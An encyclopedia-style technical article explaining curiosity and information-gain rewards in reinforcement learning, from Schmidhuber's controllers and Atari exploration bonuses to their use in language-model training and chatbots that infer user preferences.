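# Curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning and their use for learning what users want

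## Reward, curiosity and the value of a question

A curiosity reward is a reward that a learning program receives for encountering something new or becoming less uncertain, in addition to the reward for doing its task. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an artificial form of curiosity in the early 1990s. Researchers have since used it mostly to get agents through games and mazes where the ordinary reward is too rare to learn from. More recently, some have applied it to recommender systems and chatbots, which receive a bonus for finding out what a user is like or wants.

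Unlike curiosity about a maze, curiosity about a person takes up that person's time and may draw out things they would rather have kept to themselves. A reward for learning about users therefore serves them only if it leads to enough better help to justify those burdens. Most of the evidence on chatbots trained this way comes from simulated users, which are language models or simpler programs playing a person, so it cannot show how real people would respond.

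### The reinforcement learning loop

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. In a maze, the state is the agent's position and the action is a move. In a conversation, the state is everything both sides have written so far and the action is the chatbot's next message. The rule that picks the action is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the agent's expected total reward.

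Rewards that come later usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the goal. Reaching the goal in 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 at the start, and in 17 steps 0.84, so the shorter route is better. With γ = 0, the agent maximizes only its immediate reward.

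An agent struggles to learn when almost every action earns zero reward. Suppose a door opens only after ten correct choices between left and right. An agent that chooses at random gets through about once in 1,024 attempts, and with twenty choices about once in a million. Every failed attempt earns zero, whether the agent went wrong at the first choice or the last, so the rewards don't show it how to improve until it first succeeds by chance. Even then, it has to work out which of its moves mattered.

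The simplest remedy is to make the agent occasionally take a random action. Murphy notes that this explores every action at a constant rate, including those the agent already knows are useless, unless the designer reduces the randomness over time. A chatbot whose user gives one rating at the end of a long conversation has much the same problem as the agent at the door. A good question in the second message may have earned the rating, but the chatbot can't tell that from the rating alone.

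### Adding a bonus for curiosity

A curiosity bonus fills the gaps between rewards. The agent trains on a sum:

r = task reward + λ × intrinsic reward

The task reward is for the job the designer wants done. The intrinsic reward is the curiosity bonus, which the agent or a model attached to it computes from its own records, predictions or beliefs. The bonus weight λ sets how much curiosity counts relative to the task reward. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) presents the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus as the common form of the technique, and allows the weight to shrink during training.

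Designers have defined the second term in several ways. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. One common version is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the state, so the bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. A prediction-error bonus rewards the agent for reaching outcomes that its model of the environment predicted badly. An information-gain bonus rewards it for making observations that change its beliefs.

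An agent can find an observation surprising and still learn nothing from it. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, each toss is as surprising as the last, but the agent learns nothing about the coin. A prediction-error bonus can therefore keep rewarding the agent for observing pure randomness, which is the noisy-television problem, while an information-gain bonus gives no reward.

Any bonus also changes what the agent is training for. Caron and colleagues warn that a bonus that never fades may make the final policy differ from the best policy for the task. A designer can let the bonus fade out as the agent learns, or use potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score of the state in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged.

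### The user as a hidden state

One stage of training language models uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that fit these choices. In the usual formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being picked. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly.

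Developers normally use one reward model for all users. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* that this averages over people who want different things, and that training tends to settle on whatever suits the largest group. They model the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the user's type, such as a student's learning style, is a hidden part of the state. The type affects how the user replies and how the user would rate the conversation, but the chatbot can infer it only from the text.

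The chatbot can keep a belief, a probability for each possible user type, and update it after every reply using Bayes' rule. The new probability of a type is proportional to its old probability times the chance that a user of that type would give that reply. Suppose a tutor starts by giving a student equal chances of learning best from stories or from hands-on exercises. If the student then writes something that a hands-on learner is three times as likely to write as a story learner, the probability that the student is a hands-on learner rises to 75%. CURIO, the chatbot of Wan and colleagues, receives its bonus for improving a belief of this kind, so far with simulated users.

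### How much an answer tells

To pay for learning, the designer needs a measure of it. Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For a belief b over types u, it is

H(b) = −Σ b(u) log₂ b(u)

with the result in bits. (Natural logarithms give nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.) A 50/50 belief has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 belief about 0.47 bits, and certainty 0. The measure depends only on the probabilities. What the types are, and whether anyone has a use for knowing them, does not enter.

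Information gain measures how far an observation moves the belief. A standard definition is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new belief b′ from the old belief b:

KL = Σ b′(u) log₂ [b′(u) / b(u)]

The tutor's move from 50/50 to 75/25 is a gain of 0.19 bits. If the student had settled the matter completely, the gain would have been 1 bit.

With a 90/10 belief over two types, the gain from a direct question depends on the answer. It is 0.15 bits if the answer confirms the likely type and 3.32 bits if it reveals the rare one. Weighted by their probabilities, these gains average 0.47 bits, which equals the entropy of the belief before the question. In general, the KL divergence averaged over the possible answers equals the expected fall in entropy, and papers often use the two interchangeably.

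For a single answer, the KL divergence and the fall in entropy can differ, which matters when either is used as a reward. Suppose a reply moves a confident belief from 90/10 to 50/50. The KL divergence is 0.74 bits, since the agent has learned something, but the entropy has risen by 0.53 bits. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a bonus based on entropy. Its health-coaching chatbot keeps a belief about the user's health literacy and self-efficacy (roughly, confidence in one's own ability to cope). In the early turns, the chatbot receives a small bonus for any fall in the entropy of that belief and no bonus when the entropy rises. If the belief goes from 90/10 to 50/50 and back again, the chatbot is rewarded for the 0.53-bit fall even though the belief ends where it began. The small weight and the limit to early turns keep such rewards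 low but don't eliminate them.

### How much an answer is worth

An answer can give the agent a lot of information without changing its decision. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an assistant that must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline can help the assistant choose between the flights, but asking which airline the user prefers cannot, even though the answer may reveal something about the user.

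Decision theory has had a measure for this since the 1960s. The value of information is the difference between two expected rewards:

value of information = best expected reward after the answer − best expected reward now

*Value of Information* (2026), which applies the idea to conversations between people and language-model agents, adds the rule that the agent should ask only if this difference exceeds the penalty for asking. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the right flight booking scores 1, the wrong one scores 0, and the assistant believes there is a 70% chance that the user needs the early flight. Booking it straight away has an expected reward of 0.7. If the assistant knew the deadline, it would always book correctly and score 1, so the deadline question is worth 0.3. The airline question is worth nothing. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05 for the user's time and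 patience, the assistant should ask about the deadline and then book.

The calculation assumes an agent that makes the best use of any answer. Such an agent can ignore a useless answer, so a question never has negative value for it if asking carries no penalty. Huang and colleagues point out that a trained agent may misuse an answer and do worse than if it had not asked, even without a penalty for asking. They therefore measure what a question adds for the agent as it currently behaves.

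### Two traits

A simple hypothetical example shows how the two measures compare. A fitness assistant must recommend either a standard training plan or a low-impact one, and it has time to ask one question. Correct advice scores 1 and wrong advice scores 0.

- Trait A is whether the user grew up in a city. Users split 50/50, and the trait has no bearing on the plan.
- Trait B is whether the user has a knee injury. Users split 90/10, and the trait decides the plan: those with the injury need the low-impact one.

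If the assistant asks nothing, it recommends the standard plan, which is right for 90% of users. An honest answer about trait A, where the user grew up, yields 1 bit of information but doesn't change that figure, so its value of information is 0. An honest answer about trait B, the user's knee, yields only about 0.47 bits but raises the chance of correct advice from 90% to 100%, so its value of information is 0.1. An agent rewarded only for information gain therefore asks where the user grew up, even though the question about the knee would help the user more.

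With the task reward in the sum as well, the outcome turns on the bonus weight:

| The assistant asks about | Information gain | Chance of correct advice | Total reward at λ = 0.1 | Total reward at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 bits | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| trait A | 1 bit | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| trait B | 0.47 bits | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.23 |

The assistant still asks about the knee until λ reaches about 0.19, above which the extra half bit from trait A outweighs the better advice. A small bonus can therefore leave the choice of question unchanged, but the safe range depends on the stakes, and a designer will rarely know it beforehand. A small weight also doesn't protect the user's time. If the assistant may ask as many questions as it likes, it asks about the knee and then the city, as long as λ exceeds the designer's penalty per question.

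The bonus does not depend on the stakes. If the standard plan harms a user with a bad knee, and so scores −4 for that user instead of 0, recommending it without asking is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The value of asking about the knee rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but the information gain is still 0.47 bits. The bonus for a useless question also has no upper limit. If the question about the user's city is replaced with one about their birthplace, and 1,024 towns are equally likely, the useless answer yields 10 bits. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes the general criticism that expected information gain does not account for the task reward and may give a high score to irrelevant questions.

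Information gain is still a good measure in some settings. If the assistant's job were to state the probability of each trait, and its score were the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, information gain would equal value of information. The two measures also rank the questions in the fitness case the same way if the designer leaves trait A out of the user model, because the bonus doesn't reward learning about traits that the model leaves out. This solution depends heavily on the designer's choice of traits. The designer of a fitness assistant can guess that knees matter and hometowns don't, but the designer of a general chatbot has no such short list of relevant traits. The next nine cases test how much the two measures differ in practice.

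## Prediction-error bonuses in video games and the noisy television

Most research on curiosity bonuses has used video games. An agent can play millions of rounds, the score supplies the task reward, and the agent's mistakes harm no one. Many of the bonuses tested in games reward the agent for failing to predict something, an idea that goes back to a controller Schmidhuber designed in 1990.

### Schmidhuber's curious controllers

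*A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that chooses actions and a neural network, called the world model, that learns to predict what the controller will observe next. The controller receives an intrinsic reward proportional to the world model's error, so it seeks out situations that the model predicts badly. As the model trains on those situations, its error falls, and so does the reward. Schmidhuber presented this reward as a source of both curiosity and boredom. The learning algorithm that maximizes the task reward can maximize this reward too, so the controller needs no separate machinery for curiosity.

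A reward for prediction error fades only if the error falls, and in a partly random environment some error always remains. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber therefore rewarded improvement in the model's predictions instead of the error itself. He later developed this idea into a theory of compression progress. In a small artificial environment with random elements, he found that this controller could do better than earlier ones, which trained their world models by methods such as random search.

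Improvement is hard to measure in a large neural network. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues still knew of no computationally feasible way to do it when they wrote *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017). The best-known work on video games instead rewarded simpler quantities.

### Visit counts and pseudo-counts

The 1/√N novelty bonus has a theoretical basis, because an agent's uncertainty about a state shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of visits. In a video game, however, N is almost always zero, since exactly the same screen rarely appears twice. A plain count would give the same bonus to a familiar screen with one pixel changed as to a newly discovered room.

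Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate from a density model, which learns how probable each screen is in light of the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability that the model gives a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability it gives the same screen after training on it once. If the model simply counted, and the screen had appeared N times out of n, these probabilities would be N/n and (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives a formula that also works for models that don't count, the pseudo-count:

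N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the model gives a screen a probability of 0.02. If training on the screen once raises this to 0.03, the model had a lot to learn about it, and the pseudo-count is about 1.9. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The bonus is

intrinsic reward = 1/√(N̂ + 0.01)

where the 0.01 keeps the bonus finite for a completely new screen. Bellemare and colleagues used a bonus weight of 0.05, so the two screens in the example add about 0.036 and 0.0036 to the task reward. They also proved that, for a suitable density model, the information gain from a screen is at most 1/N̂. A screen with a high pseudo-count therefore has little left to teach the model.

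The hardest test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game for the Atari 2600 console whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, the player must climb ladders, dodge a creature, fetch a key and go back to a door. Most earlier agents averaged close to zero points. Bellemare and colleagues trained a standard game-playing agent with and without the bonus. After 50 million frames of play, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and the other had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points at that stage and 3,439 after 100 million frames, and one run consistently reached 6,600.

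Results on 60 Atari games with a different learning algorithm, A3C, were more mixed. A3C failed to beat random play by at least 50% on 15 games without the bonus and on 10 games with it. But in a comparison that also included an older agent, plain A3C had the best score on 26 games and A3C with the bonus on 24. The bonus raised the score on Zaxxon from 121 to 7,956 and cut the score on Up and Down from 34,363 to 8,706.

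### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues went back to prediction error and asked what the agent should be predicting. They give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It will never predict the position of every leaf, so a bonus for errors in predicting pixels would keep it watching, although the leaves make no difference to anything it does. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) tries to leave such things out of the prediction. It has three parts:

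- An encoder turns each screen s into a list of 288 numbers, the features φ(s).
- An inverse model receives the features of two successive screens and guesses which action the agent took between them.
- A forward model receives the features of the current screen and the agent's action, and predicts the features of the next screen.

The intrinsic reward is the forward model's squared error, with a scaling factor η:

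intrinsic reward = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

Here φ̂ is the prediction and φ the actual features. Because the encoder trains together with the inverse model, it learns to keep whatever helps to identify the agent's action. Leaves don't help, so nothing trains the encoder to record them, and the forward model doesn't have to predict them. But the encoder may also drop things that matter to the agent but that the agent cannot immediately influence.

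The main test was a nine-room maze in the 3D game VizDoom. The agent received a reward of 1 for finding a vest within 2,100 steps and nothing otherwise. When it started about 270 steps from the vest, A3C alone never learned the task, while A3C with ICM learned it in every run. From 350 steps away, ICM succeeded in about two-thirds of runs, and a version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. Each method had only three runs, so the success rates are rough, but luck probably doesn't explain why some methods usually succeeded and others never did.

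Pathak and colleagues also filled 40% of the agent's view with white noise, and ICM still solved the 270-step version perfectly while the pixel version struggled. When they replaced the curiosity bonus with random numbers, none of the agents found the vest, so the benefit came from what the bonus measured and not merely from adding reward to an empty maze.

### Agents trained on curiosity alone

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested whether agents could learn to play with only a prediction-error bonus in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The researchers used the game score only to evaluate the agents. They also hid the end of each game from the agents, because staying alive is enough for a high score in some games, and a signal for dying would have revealed this.

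The curious agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games when their features were learned as in ICM, and in 70% when the features came from a network with fixed random weights. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks, hitting more bricks produces more complicated patterns, so an agent seeking unpredictable patterns also scores points. It avoids losing because a new game starts with the same full wall it has seen many times. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game discovered 11 levels.

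In a few games the curious agents did worse than random play, which is a weak baseline. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works as well as it does because designers lay out games so that new sights lead players towards the goal. This limits how far the result applies to chatbots, because the surprising facts about a user are not necessarily the ones a chatbot needs to help them.

### The noisy television

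Burda and colleagues also tested the noisy-television problem, which until then had mostly been a thought experiment. They built a nine-room maze with a reward only at the far end. The agent usually learned to reach the end every time if it received a bonus, but never got there without one. Then they put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

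Prediction error fails here, as it did with the fair coin, because training removes errors caused by too few examples but not errors caused by chance. If the bonus is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome, then even with a perfect model the agent receives an average bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome. For a television with 32 equally likely channels, that is 5 bits per press, while a corridor the agent knows well gives no bonus.

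The television's bonus can outweigh the reward for the task. Suppose each button press earns a weighted bonus of 0.01, reaching the goal earns 1, and the discount factor is 0.99. Pressing the button forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, while a goal 100 steps away through familiar rooms is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. An agent that maximizes its total discounted reward will therefore keep pressing the button instead of going to the goal.

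The features that had protected ICM from white noise did not solve the noisy-television problem, probably because the agent could not influence the white noise but could change the television's picture. The inverse model identifies the button press by detecting that the picture changed, so the encoder keeps information about the picture. Simple visit counts do not help either, because a screen of static hardly ever repeats. A chatbot that earns a bonus for failing to predict its user's next message could have the same problem, since asking the user to name a random number would earn it the bonus every time.

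### Random Network Distillation

A few months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed giving the agent a prediction problem with no randomness in it. Random Network Distillation (RND) uses two networks. The target network f starts with random weights and never changes. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent visits. The bonus is the predictor's error on the current screen x:

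intrinsic reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary, but it is always the same for the same screen, so the predictor can learn it. The error is low on screens similar to those the predictor has trained on and high on unfamiliar ones, which makes it a rough substitute for a visit count. The agent no longer has to predict what happens next, so random outcomes don't in themselves cause error, though an endless supply of unfamiliar images still could.

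Burda and colleagues also had the agent estimate its future task reward and its future bonus separately. The task reward estimate covered only the current game, while the bonus estimate continued into later games. Otherwise, the agent would lose all its future bonuses if it died attempting a risky jump towards an unexplored room, and it might become too cautious to try.

They compared RND with the same learning algorithm without a bonus, and with a version that predicted the features of the next screen, on six hard Atari games. The scores are averages at the end of training:

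| Game | No bonus | Error in predicting the next screen | RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with a bonus for mispredicting the next screen did far worse than the agent with no bonus. Burda and colleagues watched the agent with the bonus play and found it going back and forth between two rooms. The game emulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a common way to stop agents from memorizing a sequence of moves. At the boundary between the rooms, the agent could therefore never predict whether its next step would take it across, so it kept earning bonuses there, as it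 would from a noisy television.

The best RND agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms and occasionally finished the level. After collecting all the rewards it could reliably get, it often did dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest it did this because such moments are hard to reach and survive, and so remained rare in its experience. The agent was also poor at long-term planning. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room lies behind two doors. The player therefore has to leave easier doors shut to save keys for the end, but the bonus did not give the agent enough incentive to do so.

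### Do the bonuses help beyond a few games?

The RND agents used a different learning algorithm from the pseudo-count agent and trained on 1.97 billion frames, about twenty times as many. A higher score could have come from any of these changes. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, presented at the 2020 ICLR machine learning conference, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) made a fairer comparison by attaching each bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, and training each version on 200 million frames. The baseline was Rainbow with occasional random actions instead of a bonus.

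On Montezuma's Revenge, RND did no better than two older kinds of pseudo-count, but all three averaged close to 5,000 points, far above random actions. ICM was only slightly better than the baseline. On the six other games that researchers regard as hard to explore, the bonuses did not visibly differ from random actions, except on Gravitar, where random actions did clearly better. Researchers had judged these games hard using weaker agents, and Rainbow could handle them without a bonus.

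Across all 60 Atari games, the bonuses raised scores on a few and lowered them by about as much on others. The gains were not concentrated in the hard games, so the losses can't be explained simply as a trade-off for more exploration where it was needed. Taïga and colleagues then tested whether the bonus settings or the length of training explained the results. Researchers usually adjust these settings on Montezuma's Revenge, so the team readjusted two of the methods on five other games. They also extended training to 1 billion frames on the hard games. Neither change altered the conclusion.

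Defenders of the bonuses can reply that the test used only part of RND. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), acknowledges that it left out companion techniques that were critical to RND's results. Taïga and colleagues answer that those techniques might have helped the other bonuses too. That is a fair point about the ranking of the bonuses, but it doesn't show how a complete RND agent would have compared with one with no bonus.

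Later bonuses have also done better. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) introduced RECODE, which estimates novelty by grouping similar observations in a large memory. Its agent reached superhuman scores on all eight hard-exploration games tested. The comparison kept the rest of the agent fixed, as Taïga and colleagues had asked, so the design of the bonus does matter. But it compared RECODE with other exploration methods on hard games, so it doesn't answer the complaint about the easy games.

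Some of the biggest gains came from a different approach, Go-Explore, described in *First return, then explore* (2020). It first searches for high-scoring routes and then trains a reliable policy on them. An early version scored about 400,000 on Montezuma's Revenge. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) found that existing bonuses still did worse in noisy environments. It proposes rewarding learning progress, much as Schmidhuber did in 1991.

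A bonus is therefore easiest to justify when the agent would otherwise almost never see a reward, as in the VizDoom maze. It is as likely to hurt as to help when ordinary trial and error already works.

### Novelty bonuses for language models that reason

Researchers now use the same bonuses to train language models to solve maths problems. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful kinds of solution more likely. The model can only learn from solutions it produces, and training tends to make these less varied. A novelty bonus might make them more varied again. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (late 2025) reported that it was still unclear which exploration methods from earlier reinforcement learning, if any, would work at this scale.

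An unrestricted bonus can reward nonsense, since nonsense can be very novel. *CDE* (2025) rewards the model for solutions to which it assigns a low probability, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. *ExTra* (2026) compares each solution with earlier ones to the same problem and gives a bonus only if the answer is correct. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) also limits the bonus to correct answers. It measures how improbable the reasoning is under a frozen earlier copy of the model, so that the standard of novelty doesn't change during training. Limiting the bonus to correct answers requires a program that can check them, and no such program exists for most conversations with users.

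Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tested what an RND bonus adds. Their version computes novelty from the language model's internal activations while it processes a solution. Leaving aside a small penalty for very long solutions, the reward is

r = correctness + λ × novelty, if the answer is correct
r = correctness, if it is not

where correctness is +1 or −1 and λ is 0.5. A correct solution therefore always earns more than an incorrect one, however novel the incorrect one is. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave the bonus to all solutions, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward with novel garbage.

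Even with this safeguard, adding the bonus directly to the training didn't help. The table gives average results on five maths benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| Correctness reward only | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| Correctness reward and novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
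| Correctness reward only, four times as long | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Separate explorer and student models | 51.8% | 83.0% |

The bonus made the solutions more varied in wording but slightly less accurate. It also lowered the model's scores on tests of general abilities, such as knowledge and following instructions, to below their starting level. Punjwani and Goldblum explain that the maths reward covers only a narrow part of what the model can do, so it neither reflects nor repairs damage to the model's other abilities.

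The last row of the table shows their alternative, which resembles Go-Explore's split between searching and learning. Explorer models, which users never interact with, train with the novelty bonus. A filter discards their wrong, overlong and repetitive solutions and keeps the shortest remaining one for each problem. A separate student model learns to imitate up to 500 of these solutions and then trains on correctness alone, with no novelty bonus. The cycle repeats over several rounds, with a smaller bonus for the explorers each time.

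This raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points over ordinary training with the same number of reinforcement learning steps. The gain comes from the whole procedure, including the filter and the imitation stage, so it doesn't measure the value of novelty alone. When Punjwani and Goldblum left out either the filter or the student's final training, the result on one of the benchmarks fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

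## Information gain as a reward: VIME and agents rewarded only for knowledge

An agent can avoid the noisy-television problem if its bonus depends on how much an observation changes its beliefs rather than on how badly it predicted the observation. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, a prediction-error bonus gives it 1 bit per flip forever, while an information-gain bonus gives it nothing.

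Now suppose the agent doesn't know the coin's bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. The early flips do teach it something. If heads and tails keep coming up equally often, the figures for the next flip are:

| Flips so far | Average surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.058 bits |
| 100 | 1 bit | 0.007 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 bit | 0.0007 bits |

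Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) work through an example of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They find that after n tries, the expected gain from another try is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the bonus shrinks without the designer having to reduce its weight.

The total information gain is also limited, because an agent that starts with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. If a chatbot's user model has eight equally likely types, its entropy is 3 bits, so the information gains from a conversation add up to at most 3 bits on average, however long the conversation lasts. This holds only if the chatbot updates its belief correctly and the user's type doesn't change.

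### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress applies the same idea to a learner that has no explicit beliefs. The learner stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for a shorter way to encode it. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines the intrinsic reward as the number of bits saved:

intrinsic reward = bits needed by the old model − bits needed by the new model

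Both models have to encode the same history. Otherwise the newest observations would add to the new model's total and hide the improvement.

Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 zeros and ones that strictly alternate. Until it notices the pattern, it needs 1,000 bits to store them. Once it can store them as "repeat 01 five hundred times", it might need 30, and it earns a reward of 970. Further zeros and ones in the same pattern earn almost nothing. Schmidhuber gives two extreme cases in which an agent earns no reward: a dark room, where the observations are already almost perfectly compressible, and a screen of white noise, where they never become compressible.

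The reward also depends on what the learner can discover. The digits of π look random to a learner that only counts how often each digit occurs, but a short program can generate all of them. A learner that searches for such programs could therefore make progress where the simpler one would find only noise.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that information gain and compression progress measure what a learner has gained only after it has done the work, but an agent has to choose what to study beforehand. They prove, in an idealized setting, that the chance of a further breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. An agent could use this to decide when to move on.

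### VIME

In 1995, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber rewarded an agent with the KL divergence between its beliefs before and after an observation. *VIME* (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), by Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), made this reward practical for neural networks and simulated robots. Visit counts work poorly for robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. Houthooft and colleagues give the example of a simulated walker whose state and action take 26 numbers to describe. Even with each number's range divided into only ten parts, a table of visits would need 10²⁶ entries.

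VIME's world model is a Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has a single value for each of its weights. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution for each weight, in this case a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together, the curves make up the agent's belief about how its environment works. The agent trains on

r = task reward + λ × KL(belief after the observation ‖ belief before it)

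Bayes' rule defines the new belief, but computing it exactly would mean summing over every possible setting of the weights. VIME instead uses variational inference, which finds the best approximation within a simple family of beliefs. Here the family consists of independent bell curves, one per weight. Training adjusts the curves to maximize

average log-probability of the data − KL(approximate belief ‖ initial belief)

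The first term favours curves that explain the observations, and the second penalizes curves that stray from the starting point without good reason.

This choice of family also makes the bonus easy to compute. If an observation changes a weight's mean from μ to μ′ and its standard deviation from σ to σ′, that weight contributes

ln(σ/σ′) + (σ′² + (μ′ − μ)²) / 2σ² − ½

nats, and the contributions of all the weights add up to the KL divergence. If a mean moves by 0.1 and the standard deviation stays at 0.2, the contribution is 0.125 nats. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same move contributes 0.5 nats, because it overturns a firmer belief.

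After each action, VIME calculates how much one training step on the new observation alone would shift the curves, and uses that amount as the bonus. It then discards the shift. It trains the network at intervals, on random samples from a store of recent observations, because consecutive observations are too alike to train on directly.

VIME also divides each bonus by a typical recent value. This partly undoes the fading of the bonus as the model learns, since an average observation late in training can still earn as large a bonus as one early in training. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the effect is the same as if the bonus had faded, because all observations earn equal bonuses once the model has learned everything. Equal bonuses give the agent no reason to prefer one action to another, unless some actions make the episode last longer.

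The main test used three simulated tasks with almost no task reward. The agent received a reward of 1 for getting a car out of a valley, swinging a pole on a cart to within about 37 degrees of upright, or moving a two-legged "cheetah" more than five units forward. Houthooft and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal, and agents given a prediction-error bonus did not do well either. Agents using VIME reached the goal in most cases.

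On tasks with more frequent rewards, Houthooft and colleagues added VIME to three different learning algorithms and improved the results in most cases. It made no difference on the simplest task, balancing a pole, where following the task reward already leads to the best policy. In the valley task, a very large λ made the agents put exploring ahead of the task and a very small one made the bonus irrelevant, but a wide range of values in between worked.

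Simpler bonuses sometimes match these results. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reproduces a comparison between VIME and a method that groups similar states and counts visits to each group. Counting did about as well as VIME in the valley, worse with the cheetah, and better on a task in which a swimming robot gathers objects. None of the VIME tasks included a noisy television, so the experiments support information gain as a way to explore but don't test its main theoretical advantage.

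### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, did test it, using a stand-in for information gain that is easier to apply to images. They trained five world models, each with different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of the models' predictions:

intrinsic reward = average of ‖prediction of model i − mean prediction‖²

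The models' predictions differ where the agent has little experience. With enough experience the predictions converge, even for random events, because a model that minimizes its squared error learns to predict the average outcome. For example, if heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the five models might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 after a few flips of a fair coin, which gives a bonus of 0.04. After thousands of flips they all predict about 0.5 and the bonus is close to zero, although the squared error of each prediction is still 0.25.

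Pathak and colleagues confirmed this with images of handwritten digits. In their environment, a 0 always led to another 0, while a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. A prediction-error bonus stayed higher for 1s than for 0s even after long training, whereas the disagreement bonus fell almost to zero for both. In a maze like the one Burda and colleagues had used, the two bonuses worked about equally well until a television was added, and then disagreement worked better.

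They also tried the method on a real robot arm with three objects on a table. After 700 interactions in training, the arm touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its test actions. Random actions did so 17% of the time, and an agent trained on prediction error did so 1% of the time. Part of the difference between the two trained agents comes from how they learned, not from the bonus itself. Disagreement depends only on the models' predictions, so the researchers could calculate directly how to change an action to increase it. The prediction-error agent had to learn by trial and error from the reward alone, which takes far more data.

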